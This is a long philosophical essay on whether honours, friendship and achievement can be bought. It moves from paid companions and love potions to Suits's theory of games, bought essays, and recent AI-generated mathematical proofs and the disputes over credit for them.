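Prescription medicines are a counterexample to Taylor's definition of buying. A patient needs a prescription as well as the money, but she still buys the tablets. The definition is therefore too strict, and it doesn't explain why the World Ethics Prize differs from a bribed Nobel.

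The money doesn't affect whom the Sisters choose. They first decide who deserves the prize, and the donation determines only whether they award it. So when they announce that they judged this woman the most deserving, they are telling the truth. The runner-up could not get the prize for $100,000 or for $100 million. It also helps that the money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. If it went to the Order, the Sisters would have a reason to favour people likely to pay when judging who is most deserving.

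The winner must therefore deserve the prize as well as pay for it. Brennan and Jaworski are right that a genuine honour can have a price, and we can say that the winner bought her prize, as the patient bought her tablets. But Taylor needs to claim only that money cannot get an honour for someone who has not earned it, and the prize example does not refute that.

The prize would be less impressive if, when the first choice declined to pay, the Sisters went down their list until somebody agreed. The winner would then be the most deserving person willing to pay $100,000, who might be second on the list or far below that. The Sisters could still describe the award truthfully, but only if they said that willingness to pay was a condition of winning.

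Even under the original rules, a saint who could not pay $100,000 would not win. After fifty years, the list of winners would contain only admirable people who could pay. Each of them would deserve to be on it, but it would be a mistake to read it as a list of the most admirable people of the past half-century.

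## Love and friendship: the view that they must be a response to the person

The explanation that works for honours does not apply to friendship or love, because people do not have to deserve either. Dull and selfish people can have real friends, and newborn babies have done nothing to earn their parents' love.

Suppose the lonely uncle has two regular visitors. Martin, whom the family secretly pays £50 a visit, comes on Tuesdays. Vera, a former neighbour whom nobody pays, comes on Thursdays. Each brings soup, plays cribbage, listens to the same stories about the merchant navy and leaves at nine. This goes on for two years, and the uncle likes them equally. Then the family runs short of money and stops the payments. Martin never comes back, while Vera keeps visiting.

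Most people would conclude that Martin had never been the uncle's friend, rather than that he stopped being one after two years. Yet he did everything Vera did during those two years. Philosophers have looked for the difference between them in Martin's reasons for coming, in what he would have accepted in exchange for the friendship, and in what he would have done if circumstances had changed.

### Attitudes that depend on their reasons

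Sparks argues in *Can't Buy Me Love* that love, admiration, respect and gratitude are the attitudes they are because of what they respond to. Someone who admires a person must feel warmly about them because of features she takes to be admirable, and a payment to her is not such a feature. If Martin has a warm feeling on Tuesdays because of the £50, he is responding to the money, however much his feeling resembles Vera's affection.

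Sparks's view goes further than Brennan and Pettit's point that nobody can decide to feel esteem. If a pill let people produce the feeling whenever someone paid them to, that obstacle would disappear, but on Sparks's view the feeling still would not be admiration, because the payment would be the reason for it. Friendship is also not one of Elster's by-products, since the uncle can openly look for a friend and find one.

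Generosity looks like a counterexample. If a woman gives a hospital a million pounds and a nurse there admires her for it, the donor seems to have bought the nurse's admiration. Sparks replies that the nurse admires the donor's generosity rather than trading her admiration for the gift. If it were a trade, she would only be "admiring" the donor to keep her side of a bargain. Making admiration a condition of the gift would also make the gift less generous, so the nurse would have less to admire.

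Sparks bases this view on a difference between exchanges and gifts. In an exchange, each side gives only if it gets something back. Friends often return favours, but they don't do each one on the condition that it is returned. He has asked people whether they would pay for sex in a world where it was legal, socially accepted and harmless to everyone involved. Many said no, because they wanted a partner who wanted them. This evidence is informal, and people may give a philosopher the answer that sounds respectable, but it suggests that many see paid sex and sex with someone who wants them as different goods. Sparks regrets that Sandel describes such cases as markets "corrupting" a good, partly because the word implies that the bought version is worse, when some people might reasonably prefer a companion who leaves at the end of the paid hour.

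Sparks develops the argument for admiration, but it is harder to say what love should respond to. Parents do not love a baby for its accomplishments. If Vera came only because the uncle tells good stories, she would have a reason to drop him for a better storyteller, and we might wonder whether she was his friend. So love seems to be a response to a particular person, and perhaps to a shared history, more than to attractive qualities. The case against Martin does not depend on this question, because the £50 is neither a quality of the uncle nor part of a history with him.

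### The million-dollar offer

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz instead emphasised what friends refuse to trade. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, examines his argument through a story in which an eccentric billionaire offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. The million stands for ordinary market goods such as cars, cruises and fine meals. It does not stand for a life-saving operation for her mother, because that would make the choice a different one.

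According to Raz, a friend would refuse the offer and resent it. He thinks that social conventions make these responses part of what friendship is, and that they express respect for the friendship. They must therefore rest on some belief about how friendship compares with money. Believing that friendship is worth less than money, or exactly as much, would not explain the respect. Raz also rules out the belief that friendship is worth more, because people who held it should be glad to buy friends, and they are not. On that belief, Chang remarks, her friendship with Eve would be a bargain at $99.99. The remaining possibility is the belief that the two are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Raz concludes that only people with this belief can have friends. In his view, those who put money first are "simply incapable of having friends", though they are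 not making a mistake.

Raz objects to taking cash in direct exchange for giving up a friend, but he does not demand that friends ignore money altogether. Many people move away from a friend for a better-paid job, and nobody takes offence at the idea.

Chang doubts that friends need any such belief. If the billionaire offers one dollar, Eve's friend can judge that the friendship is worth more than two packs of bubble gum and still be her friend. Someone who couldn't judge this would seem a worse friend. A person might also adopt a view about comparability after a philosophy seminar, and it would be odd if adopting it could show that none of her past relationships had been friendships.

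Her other main objection is that incomparability is symmetrical. If friendship is incomparable with money, money is also incomparable with friendship, so believing that they are incomparable cannot express a higher regard for friendship. Chang suspects the argument is appealing because people also use "incomparable" more loosely, as when a critic calls a pianist's performance incomparable to mean it is far better than the others.

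So a friend can refuse the million simply because the friendship is worth more. Chang calls a good A *emphatically better* than a good B if A is better than B and also better than any good of B's type that is at least as good as B. Her friendship with Eve is emphatically better than a million dollars if it remains better however many millions the billionaire adds. But Chang thinks a slightly forced friendship with a local butcher, consisting of pleasantries about children and the weather, is clearly worth less than the million.

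If friendship is worth more than money, it may seem puzzling that people do not buy friends. Raz mentions one possible answer, that people might rank avoiding a direct exchange first, the friendship second and the money third. He accepts that this ranking would fit their choices but denies that it reflects how they value things. Chang suggests that people are unwilling to buy friends mainly because it is impossible. They can buy the conditions for a friendship, but they cannot acquire real concern for another person "after a visit to the ATM". She imagines a deal in which God takes her yacht and alters the past so that she and another person have a history as friends. She thinks a lonely person with plenty of possessions would and should accept such a deal.

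Chang has the stronger argument, but neither side explains why the uncle's family failed to buy him a friend. Martin might refuse to abandon the uncle for a million dollars because he takes pride in keeping his contracts, while Chang might give up the butcher for a million even though the butcher is a friend. Refusing to give up a friendship for money is good evidence of how much it matters to someone, but a hired companion can refuse such an offer just as firmly.

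### What would happen if the money stopped

Refusing a bribe is only one of the things a friend would do if circumstances changed. Philip Pettit built a general theory on this idea in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) and restated it in a reply to critics, *Restating the claims* (Pettit, 2018). A lover gives care and a friend gives favour, which Pettit calls *thin* benefits because anyone might provide them for any motive. Love and friendship are *robust* goods, which require a person to provide the thin benefit now and to be disposed to provide it in a range of other possible situations. A loving partner, unlike a fair-weather friend, would still provide care in some situations where they were "not inclined, or not pressured, to provide it".

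Ferguson (2018), in *On Love's Robustness*, sets out three conditions that Pettit places on the range of situations in which a loving person must provide care. *Priming* limits the range to situations where the need exists, since nobody has to comfort a friend over the death of a pet that is still alive. *Support* excludes situations where there are stronger competing reasons, as when comforting the friend would mean seriously harming someone else. *Modesty* excludes situations where the person has lost the disposition to care, because falling out of love next year does not show that there is no love now. On this account, A's care for B is love if and only if A actually provides it and would provide it in every situation that meets all three conditions.

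The theory seems to fit the two visitors well. Vera would have come even if the uncle had been in a foul mood or his stories had bored her that week, while Martin would have come only as long as somebody paid him. On this view, they differed from the first visit, and the end of the payments only revealed the difference.

Pettit also explains why the uncle has reason to care about this even if the family's money were certain to last. People want to make harm from natural dangers, such as a virus, less likely. When the danger comes from another person's will, they also want security, meaning that the other person's attitude rules out certain ways of treating them. A man who knows that his wife is very unlikely to leave him for gaining weight still has reason to be glad that she wouldn't consider his weight in deciding whether to stay.

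Ferguson argues that the theory counts some care as love when it isn't. He describes a gold digger who cares attentively for a rich partner in the hope of an inheritance. If the fortune vanished, so would the gold digger's disposition to provide care. But the modesty condition excludes situations in which the disposition has vanished, so the lack of care there doesn't count against the gold digger, whose care qualifies as love. For the same reason, Martin qualifies as a friend if he visits reliably whenever he expects to be paid.

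Ferguson adds the stranger result that the more fickle lover has the better chance of passing the test. Suppose a bad haircut would stop A from caring for B. If A would still have the disposition to care after the haircut but would not act on it, then A does not love B now. If the haircut would destroy the disposition completely, the test does not count that situation, and A may love B now.

In the 2018 reply, which answers a different article by Ferguson, Pettit says that a gold digger "retains a disposition to sponge on me" after the money has gone and merely loses the opportunity. Martin, likewise, would still be disposed to visit for pay. This gets both cases right, but it does so by describing the disposition in terms of what the person is after. If we describe Martin's disposition only as one to bring soup and play cribbage on Tuesdays, it ended when the payments did.

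For this reason Ferguson's own account centres on motives. He defines an act of love as an act of care done for reasons appropriate to love, and being in love as a disposition to perform such acts in enough of the situations that call for them. He leaves open which reasons are appropriate, though he says they generally concern the other person and often that person's welfare or happiness. A single act can therefore be loving even if a small change would have prevented it, but being in love requires a disposition that would survive some such changes.

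In his review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Hurley makes a similar objection using a case without money. He imagines that someone has conditioned a stranger, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to do him favours permanently and perhaps more reliably than his friends do. Hurley might value the favours, but he would not think he had gained a friend. Similarly, if the uncle's family had set up a trust to pay Martin for life, his visits would have been much more dependable, but he would have been no more of a friend. Robustness helps to measure how deep a friendship is, but it cannot turn hired or conditioned help into friendship.

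### Slaves, potions and drugs

Jean-Paul Sartre made a related point about force in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). He wrote that a tyrant is content with fear, but a man who wants to be loved "does not desire the enslavement of the beloved". Such a man also does not want to be the object of a passion that "flows forth mechanically", in the translation on the quotation site Kwize. Sartre thought that Tristan and Isolde, the lovers of medieval legend, become "less interesting" if a potion makes them fall in love. HuffPost's *Sartre on Love, Sexual Desire and Relationships* says this is because a potion would cut out their consciousness.

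Sartre thought this put the lover in an impossible position. *A God After All?*, an essay in the literary journal *Arachne*, describes the lover as wanting to be loved "by a freedom" while demanding that this freedom stop being free. He wants the beloved to choose him but to be unable to choose otherwise. The essay takes this as a sign that Sartre could not make sense of real personal relationships.

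Pettit's theory makes the paradox look less severe. Pettit holds that a loving person is free to give up the disposition at any time, with no legal penalty. But while she has it, she does not calculate afresh what would suit her best each time her partner needs something. A lover who wants this kind of security wants the beloved to stay because of her own commitments, which leave her freer than a chain or a potion would.

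Something like a love potion may become possible. Researchers transferred a gene for a hormone receptor from prairie voles, which tend to pair for life, to the brains of meadow voles, which do not. The meadow voles began to form pair bonds. In 2008 Julian Savulescu and Anders Sandberg cited this work when they proposed developing drugs to sustain human relationships, and perhaps to start them. They argued that stable relationships make people happier and healthier.

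Nyholm, in *Love Troubles* (2015), replied that people want love for its own sake and not only for its effects on their health, and he asked whether a drug could provide that kind of love. He imagined someone discovering that their partner has needed drugs all along to stay attached to them. He expected that most people would find this disappointing, and that they would welcome learning that a partner they had thought dependent on the drugs had never taken any.

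The philosopher Emma Gordon objected that Nyholm had confused what causes love with how one person loves another. She argued that drugs might help cause an attachment in which one person still values the other for who they are. Similarly, in a football match, scoring one more goal than Motherwell is what makes Partick Thistle the winners, whatever the players ate for breakfast. Nyholm (2024), in *More love troubles*, answers that football has rules that define winning, but love has no such rules. He thinks that when people want to be loved for who they are, they want who they are to be part of the cause.

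Nyholm illustrates this with Cupid's arrow, which hits A while B happens to be standing nearby. A immediately starts to value B for B's own sake and can sincerely say so. Nyholm thinks that even if B had hoped for A's love, B would much prefer A to have come to it by getting to know B. Nyholm and Gordon end up fairly close, since both accept that the more a drug has to contribute, the less the result resembles the love people want.

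### Money, control or the wrong reason

Money cannot be the general cause of these failures, because the cases of the potion, the arrow and the conditioned stranger involve no payment. Chang's bargain with God supports the same conclusion. She pays for the friendship with a yacht, but the other person cares about her because of their history together and doesn't know about the yacht.

Control is a better candidate, since potions and conditioning both let one person decide what another will feel, but it doesn't cover every case. B did not ask Cupid to shoot, and B would have much the same complaint if a fever had affected A's brain and caused the attachment. People also influence one another's feelings without spoiling them. A man who learns to cook and to listen because he wants a particular woman to love him is trying to change how she feels, but if he succeeds, she loves him partly for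 things that are now true of him.

von Platz, in *Person to Person*, suggests a different way to understand what is wrong with buying. He holds that the main worry about selling sex, votes or organs concerns how the sale relates one person to another, as when a buyer treats the seller as a thing with a price. This may well be the right account of why some purchases wrong the seller. It does not explain the uncle's situation. He has bought nothing, knows nothing about the payments and treats Martin with perfect courtesy, and he still lacks the friend he thinks he has.

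In all three cases, the reason for the attention is something other than the person who receives it. Martin responds to a fee, the tyrant's subject to a threat, and the conditioned stranger to his conditioning.

If Cupid's arrow made A love B, A might still sincerely give B's kindness and laugh as his reasons. He would pass any test that looked only at the reasons he gives, so the explanation must also require that those reasons actually produce or sustain the love. Ordinary love has accidental causes too, such as a shared train compartment or a lonely winter. These are usually enabling means because they give two people the chance to notice each other, whereas the arrow replaces the noticing. A drug that lifted a depression, so that someone could again take an interest in his wife, would be more like the train compartment. If A and B spent twenty years together and A would now love B without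 the arrow, B would have much less to complain about.

### Couples and carers who pay each other

The sociologist Viviana Zelizer challenges the view that money spoils intimacy. In *The Purchase of Intimacy* (2005), she argues that people mix the two all the time. Parents pay nannies and give their children allowances, divorced spouses pay alimony, and relatives leave one another houses. In her account, people protect their relationships by taking care to match the kind of payment to the kind of relationship, rather than by keeping money out, so that an allowance does not look like a wage or a gift like a fee.

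This evidence causes the most trouble for Raz. When a widow accepts compensation for her husband's death, including a sum set by a court for the loss of his companionship, nobody infers that she did not love him. Raz could reply that she never agreed to a trade and would have refused one. That defends his claim about what friends and spouses refuse, but not his claim about what they must believe, because she may well think the sum is far too low, and that judgment compares her marriage with money. His appeal to social conventions is also weaker if couples and families keep adjusting those conventions to suit themselves.

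Pettit's view faces a narrower difficulty. Suppose a daughter leaves her job to nurse her father and draws a wage from his savings. When the savings run out, she has to go back to work and can visit only on Sundays. Her care falls off when the money stops, just as Martin's did. The support condition can deal with this case, because her need to earn a living now competes with her father's needs. But the case shows that stopping the money is a poor test by itself. An observer would also have to know why the visits stopped, since Martin may have stopped because he needed to earn money for rent.

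The daughter's wage is consistent with Sparks's view, because her father's savings pay for her time and her love is still a response to him. Sparks allows for such combinations. He notes that a bought vote rules out a freely given one, because the voter has only one vote to cast, but an author who sells someone an acknowledgement can also give that person one out of real gratitude. He thinks that whether love can exist alongside payment may depend on the psychology of the people involved. Zelizer's examples show how hard Sparks's view can be to apply. The daughter herself may not know whether she would have left her job without the wage.

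They also suggest that the uncle's family might not have wasted their money. Martin might have grown fond of the uncle over two winters of cribbage and kept visiting after the payments stopped. The fee would then have been an enabling means, because Martin got to know the uncle through the visits it paid for.

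## Achievement: the view that it must be one's own doing

Honours and friendship depend on other people, whom a buyer might try to bribe or hire, but an achievement can be entirely private. A woman who swims across a lake with nobody watching has still swum across it. If she had paid a boatman to take her, she would have reached the same shore without swimming. The usual explanation is that an achievement includes both the result and the way someone reached it.

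### Suits's definition of a game

*The Grasshopper* (1978), a book about games by Bernard Suits, gives the most exact account of how a goal can include the way of reaching it. Ludwig Wittgenstein had doubted that all games have any one feature in common. Suits, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo, disagreed and built up a definition of games step by step.

A game has a goal that someone can describe without mentioning the rules. In golf, the goal is for the ball to end up in the hole. Suits calls this the *prelusory* goal, from the Latin word for play. The rules forbid the more efficient ways of reaching it. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but the rules require him to hit it there with a club. The players accept the rules just because the rules make the activity possible. A postman who walks his round because his employer won't pay for a van also uses an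 inefficient means, but he isn't playing a game, since he would take the van if he could. Suits sums up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

In a marathon, the prelusory goal is to cross the finish line before the other runners, and taking the subway is an efficient way to achieve it. Rosie Ruiz apparently tried this in New York in 1979, when a photographer met her on the subway during the race. Officials gave her a finishing time, which qualified her for the Boston Marathon. In Boston, she joined the course near the end and was the first woman to cross the line. The organisers took away her title eight days later.

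Ruiz crossed the finish line, but on Suits's account she could not have won, even if nobody had ever found out that she cheated, because winning means reaching the goal within the rules. Suits says that cheats recognise a game's goal but not its rules. He contrasts them with triflers, who follow the rules but ignore the goal, like a chess player who makes only legal moves but never tries for checkmate.

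The marathon is the clearest example of a goal that excludes efficient means, because the exclusion is written in a rulebook. People can argue about why a paid companion is not a friend, but it is obvious why a runner can't take the train to the finish. The exclusion is also narrow. A runner can take the same train to the start, and she can pay for a coach, a physiotherapist and a month at altitude. She wants every advantage the rules allow, and she can buy many of them, but she has to do the running herself.

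### Difficult work that is not a game

Many achievements are not games. A biologist who spends ten years developing a malaria vaccine uses the most efficient methods she can find, and she would probably be delighted if somebody handed her a working vaccine tomorrow. Gwen Bradford's theory in *Achievement* (2015) covers both the biologist and the runner. Bradford holds that an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product that the process *competently causes*. By her definition, a process is difficult if it takes intense effort, and it competently causes the product only if the person understands well enough how her actions bring the product about. An alchemist who works for years to make gold, and unknowingly brews an effective medicine, has worked hard and caused something valuable, but he has not caused it competently.

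The product of an achievement can be worthless. A marathon runner produces only her own presence at the finish line, and her achievement lies almost entirely in the process. The biologist's vaccine, by contrast, would be worth having however she came by it.

Someone who pays for a result may still meet Bradford's conditions for achievement. Suppose a man works double shifts for twenty years, saves £50,000 and pays a ghostwriter to produce a novel. The process took great effort, and he understood exactly how paying a writer leads to a book. He seems to have achieved something, but his achievement was getting a novel written, much as a film producer gets a film made. If he wanted to have written a novel, he has failed. As with Stein's three people who wanted a Nobel Prize, the description under which he wanted the book matters.

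Robert Nozick argued that people do care about doing things themselves. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined an *experience machine* that could give someone any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, partly because they want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them. He also imagined a *result machine*, which would produce in the world any result its user would have produced. Using it is closer to hiring someone to write the novel, because the novel would really exist. Nozick still found such machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them.

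People's refusal to enter the experience machine is weaker evidence than it looks that they care about more than their experiences. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along, and asked whether they would leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in is therefore probably reluctance to change. But about half would have given up the only life they knew for an unknown real one, which is hard to explain if they cared only about their experiences.

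### Tools and substitutes

Almost every achievement involves help, much of it paid for, so anyone who holds this view needs a way to tell a tool from a substitute. The difference depends on whether the help leaves the person to do the part she wanted to do, or claims to have done, and not on how much help she gets. A bicycle adds far more to a rider's speed than shoes add to a runner's, but we still credit the rider with winning the Tour de France.

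Coaching is the easy case, since a coach tells a runner how to train but does none of the running. Shoes are a slightly harder case. Wouter Hoogkamer and colleagues (2018) found that a prototype Nike shoe with a thick, springy sole and a carbon plate cut the energy runners used by about 4%. In 2020 World Athletics, the sport's governing body, limited road shoes to a 40-millimetre sole and a single plate. A runner in such shoes still runs every mile, so the shoes are tools. The objection to them was mostly about fairness, because a runner might record a faster time only because her shoes were newer than her rivals'.

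Climbers disagree about bottled oxygen because they want different things. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay used it when they made the first ascent of Everest in 1953. In 1978 Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler became the first to reach the summit without it. Oxygen is a tool for someone who wants to climb the mountain, since she still has to do the climbing. But if she wants to find out whether she can cope with the thin air, the oxygen would do for her what she came to do herself.

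A ghostwriter can write a person's book for them, but can't always supply what the public values in it. J. R. Moehringer ghostwrote *Open*, the memoir of the tennis player Andre Agassi. According to *assisted authorship*, by the blogger garethsprice, Moehringer turned down Agassi's offer of a co-author credit, then found himself yelling at the television for Agassi to say his name while Agassi accepted praise on a talk show. The blogger adds that nobody calls Agassi a fraud. Most readers wanted to read about Agassi's life, which Moehringer could not have lived for him, though any praise for the sentences belonged to Moehringer.

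AI has revived the argument. Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, recently told the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg that he had not written his autobiography himself, because he had used AI. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, replies that an author is the person who can answer for a text, even if it did not all come from them. He thinks AI does harm when it erodes people's capacity to understand, evaluate and redirect the work. Being able to answer for a book is a sensible test of who should take responsibility for it, but a poor test of who wrote it, because a student who buys an essay can also answer for it if she studies it until she can defend every line.

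### Paid essays

A university essay is like a game in that hardly anyone needs the essay itself, and the rules forbid the quickest way of producing it. But students don't have to accept the rules for the sake of the activity, as Suits's players do. The university imposes them so that students will learn and so that it can tell who has learned, and a student who only wants the degree has a reason to pay someone else to write the essay.

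In *How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education and Is It Increasing?* (2018), Philip Newton reviewed 65 studies going back to 1978, with 54,514 participants. On average, 3.5% of students admitted to paying someone to do their work. In samples from 2014 onwards, the figure was 15.7%. Newton cautions that students had become more willing to report cheating of every kind, so the rise may not be specific to bought work. He also thinks the design of most of the surveys made under-reporting likely.

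Guy Curtis and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for under-reporting in a survey of Australian students by giving them an incentive to answer truthfully. They estimated that about 8% had bought and submitted work from commercial services, well above the share who admitted it. That is half of Newton's figure for recent years, so neither figure is very reliable.

Students can now get much the same service almost free. In a survey of 1,041 British undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute, Josh Freeman (2025) found that 88% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Most used it for things like explaining concepts or summarising articles, which are closer to tutoring, but 18% had put AI-generated text directly into their work. Such a student has done and learned the same amount whether she paid £200 or nothing.

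These surveys show that many people are happy to buy grades, not that they are happy to buy achievements. A bought essay can get a student a grade, a degree and perhaps a job, as long as nobody notices. It fakes only what the grade is supposed to show. A student who wanted to find out whether she could write a good essay would have no reason to buy one.

### What computing bought in mathematics

Mathematicians now face a version of this choice at the highest level of their subject. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Anthropic published a proof in November 2026, and OpenAI published another a few hours later. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that both proofs concern the *permanent* of a matrix, a number calculated from a table of numbers. Computers can quickly calculate the better-known determinant, which adds up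 the same combinations of entries but with alternating plus and minus signs. The proofs show that nobody can calculate the permanent in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

A few days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that he posted a four-page note and a formal proof in 17 million lines of Lean.

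In both cases computing produced a checked theorem, which is as true as it would have been if a person had found it with a pencil. For anyone who wants to know whether VP equals VNP, or to build on the answer, a machine is a legitimate means. Mathematics differs from the marathon because mathematicians had not been avoiding an easy method to make the problem more interesting. They had no easy method until recently.

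Miek Messerschmidt, a mathematician in Johannesburg, was stuck on a problem that Claude solved within 30 minutes. He told Coda Story that he was relieved, because he no longer had to go down a dead end, but also disconcerted. His relief makes sense if he wanted the answer, but others want to do the thinking themselves. One mathematician, quoted in the University of Edinburgh's announcement of a declaration on AI, compares mathematical ideas to children that must grow over the years, and ponders them without AI.

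Suits anticipated this second attitude. *The Grasshopper* describes a utopia where machines do all the necessary work and computers hold the answer to every scientific question. A man called Seeker still wants to look for the truth, so he declines to look up the answers, like someone solving a crossword. Suits concludes that Seeker's research has become a game. A mathematician who turns down an available proof so that she can find her own has also turned her work into a game. She may enjoy it just as much, but she can no longer say that other people need her to find the proof.

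### Understanding

The most prominent critics of these developments are 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, who published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026 (Tao, 2026). They don't dispute the theorems, and they accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies rushing to announce results will produce many true statements but few ideas that anyone absorbs.

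The Riemann proof illustrates the worry. Someone who read one line of the Lean archive every second, without sleeping, would need more than six months to finish it, and might not understand much more at the end. The computer's check shows that the theorem is true but doesn't help anyone understand why.

Still, a machine-made proof does not prevent understanding in the way a bribe prevents honest judgement. Mathematicians can study it, shorten it and extract its ideas. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes this point in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He says it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, but that this was already true of some human work. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. András Juhász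 of Oxford goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

Nguyen and Juhász are right that the proofs can help. But understanding, like running a marathon, is something nobody can pay another person to do for them. A mathematician can buy a proof, a textbook and a patient tutor, all of which can help her understand, but she still has to follow the argument herself. The medallists worry most that people will stop making that effort once the answer is known. They also point out that supervisors often choose problems mainly to develop a student's skills. If a machine solves such a problem first, the student may lose that training, even though mathematics gains a theorem.

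### Who proved it?

Mathematicians also disagree about who should get the credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which has more than 4,400 signatories and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, reserves credit and responsibility for humans. Most publishers refuse to list AI tools as authors because, according to *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (2026), nobody can hold such tools morally responsible for what they contribute.

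The companies have followed other rules. *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (Linford, 2026) notes that Anthropic credited its proof about VP and VNP to a Claude model. OpenAI listed only itself as the author of its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem in geometry. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that a blogger named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result, and that people should not single out those "at the end of the funnel".

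Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney signed the Leiden Declaration but wrote beside his signature that allowing only human authors was already unrealistic. The mathematician Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, defends the rule as a political statement in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. He does not think it follows from the concept of an author.

Much of this dispute arises because an author's name on a paper has meant both that this person found the result and that this person will take responsibility for it. A company can take responsibility for a proof that none of its staff found. Bradford's theory helps with the question of who found it. If a researcher typed in a well-known problem and the model did the rest, she did not do the difficult part. The engineers who built the model did something very difficult and understood a good deal about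 how to do it, but their achievement was building a machine that can prove theorems, and they may be unable to explain the proof.

In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that as machines do more of the work, valuable results appear for which no person deserves much credit. They call this an *achievement gap*, and it mirrors the better-known responsibility gap, where a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame. It worries them because achievement is part of what makes work meaningful. In mathematics the gap is only partial, since somebody may still choose the problem or supply a decisive idea. But mathematicians are quickly making more use of AI. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share of preprints acknowledging any use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Of the August preprints,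 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

People can sell the credit for work when nobody can see who did it. Paper mills already sell places on the author lists of dubious papers. Daily Baltic's *Paper mills offered research paper authorship for up to $800* (2026) reports that Estonian journalists contacted seven of them and had offers within half an hour. *Opening Pandora's box* (2026) matched offers on social media to 2,062 papers in the proceedings of engineering conferences. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, imagines a firm that uses AI to find and solve worthwhile problems, checks the proofs by computer, and sells the authorship to mathematicians. Only the authorship would be false, so journals would have no errors in the mathematics to catch.

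Giovanni Mongardi, in a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted, argues that nobody can claim authorship of a result in a world where AI proves theorems. His argument compares two cases. Everyone condemns buying a finished paper, even if the buyer then rewrites it and learns its contents, but some people accept giving a known question to an AI model, then understanding the answer and writing it up. Mongardi thinks nobody could tell these cases apart. They do seem alike as far as discovery goes, but they differ in what the person claims. If someone reports that the model found the proof and that she checked and explained it, she has told the truth, and checking and explaining can be hard work.

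Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, suggests giving people credit only for what standard AI tools could not reproduce, even if they did the rest by hand. This may be a reasonable way to measure what a paper adds to mathematics, but it is a bad measure of achievement. If a woman spends five years finding a proof that a model could produce in an hour, her work is as difficult as it would have been before the model existed. Similarly, running a marathon is no less of an achievement because trains are faster.

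Universities, however, hire mathematicians largely for the theorems they have published. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect this "ownership culture" to give way to one that values understanding and judgement. They propose that hiring committees rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination, where a candidate who had bought her papers would at least have to understand them.

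## The view that no good is closed to money in principle

According to the explanations so far, money can't buy honours, friendship or achievement because of what these goods are. Some defenders of markets think the reason is mostly custom. In their view, people in modern Western societies have learned to see money as cold and insulting, and could learn to see it differently.

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski defend this view in *Markets Without Limits* (2016). They argue that if someone may have a thing and give it away, she may also buy and sell it, except in special circumstances. The book's second chapter takes this thesis as its title, "If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money."

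They accept that many sales are wrong. Nobody should sell child pornography, but nobody should have it either, so the selling is not the source of the wrong. A shopkeeper should not sell a baseball bat to a man who has just said he will beat his girlfriend to death with it, but giving him one would be just as bad. A student who submits a bought essay does wrong because she plagiarises, and she would do the same wrong with a free one. They would happily pay an essay mill for five pages on "the importance of purple fruit", which they think would be harmless as long as nobody handed the essay in.

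To refute the thesis, a critic has to find something that people may give away but may not sell. In their *Cato Unbound* essay of the same title, Brennan and Jaworski add that the objection must hold however anyone designs the market. Objecting that people who sell kidneys are desperate or badly informed is not enough, because a market could admit only sellers who are neither. They later built this condition into the thesis in *If You Can Do It For Free, There Is Some Way ...*, a reply to a review by Geoffrey Hodgson, where they claim only that some realistic way of structuring the market would make the sale permissible.

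They do not claim to have a general proof. In another chapter, *What the Commodification Debate Is and Is Not About*, they explain that they answer the critics' objections one at a time and leave the critics to find better ones.

### What the thesis leaves open

This thesis is about what people may buy, and it does not imply that every permissible purchase will succeed. A woman who offers a stranger £500 to be her friend may wrong nobody, but she still won't get a friend. Brennan and Jaworski could say that the lonely uncle's family did wrong only by deceiving him, and that Martin's visits would have been just as deceitful if he had pretended to be a friend without being paid, perhaps to win a bet. They may well be right, but the uncle would still be mistaken in thinking that Martin was his friend.

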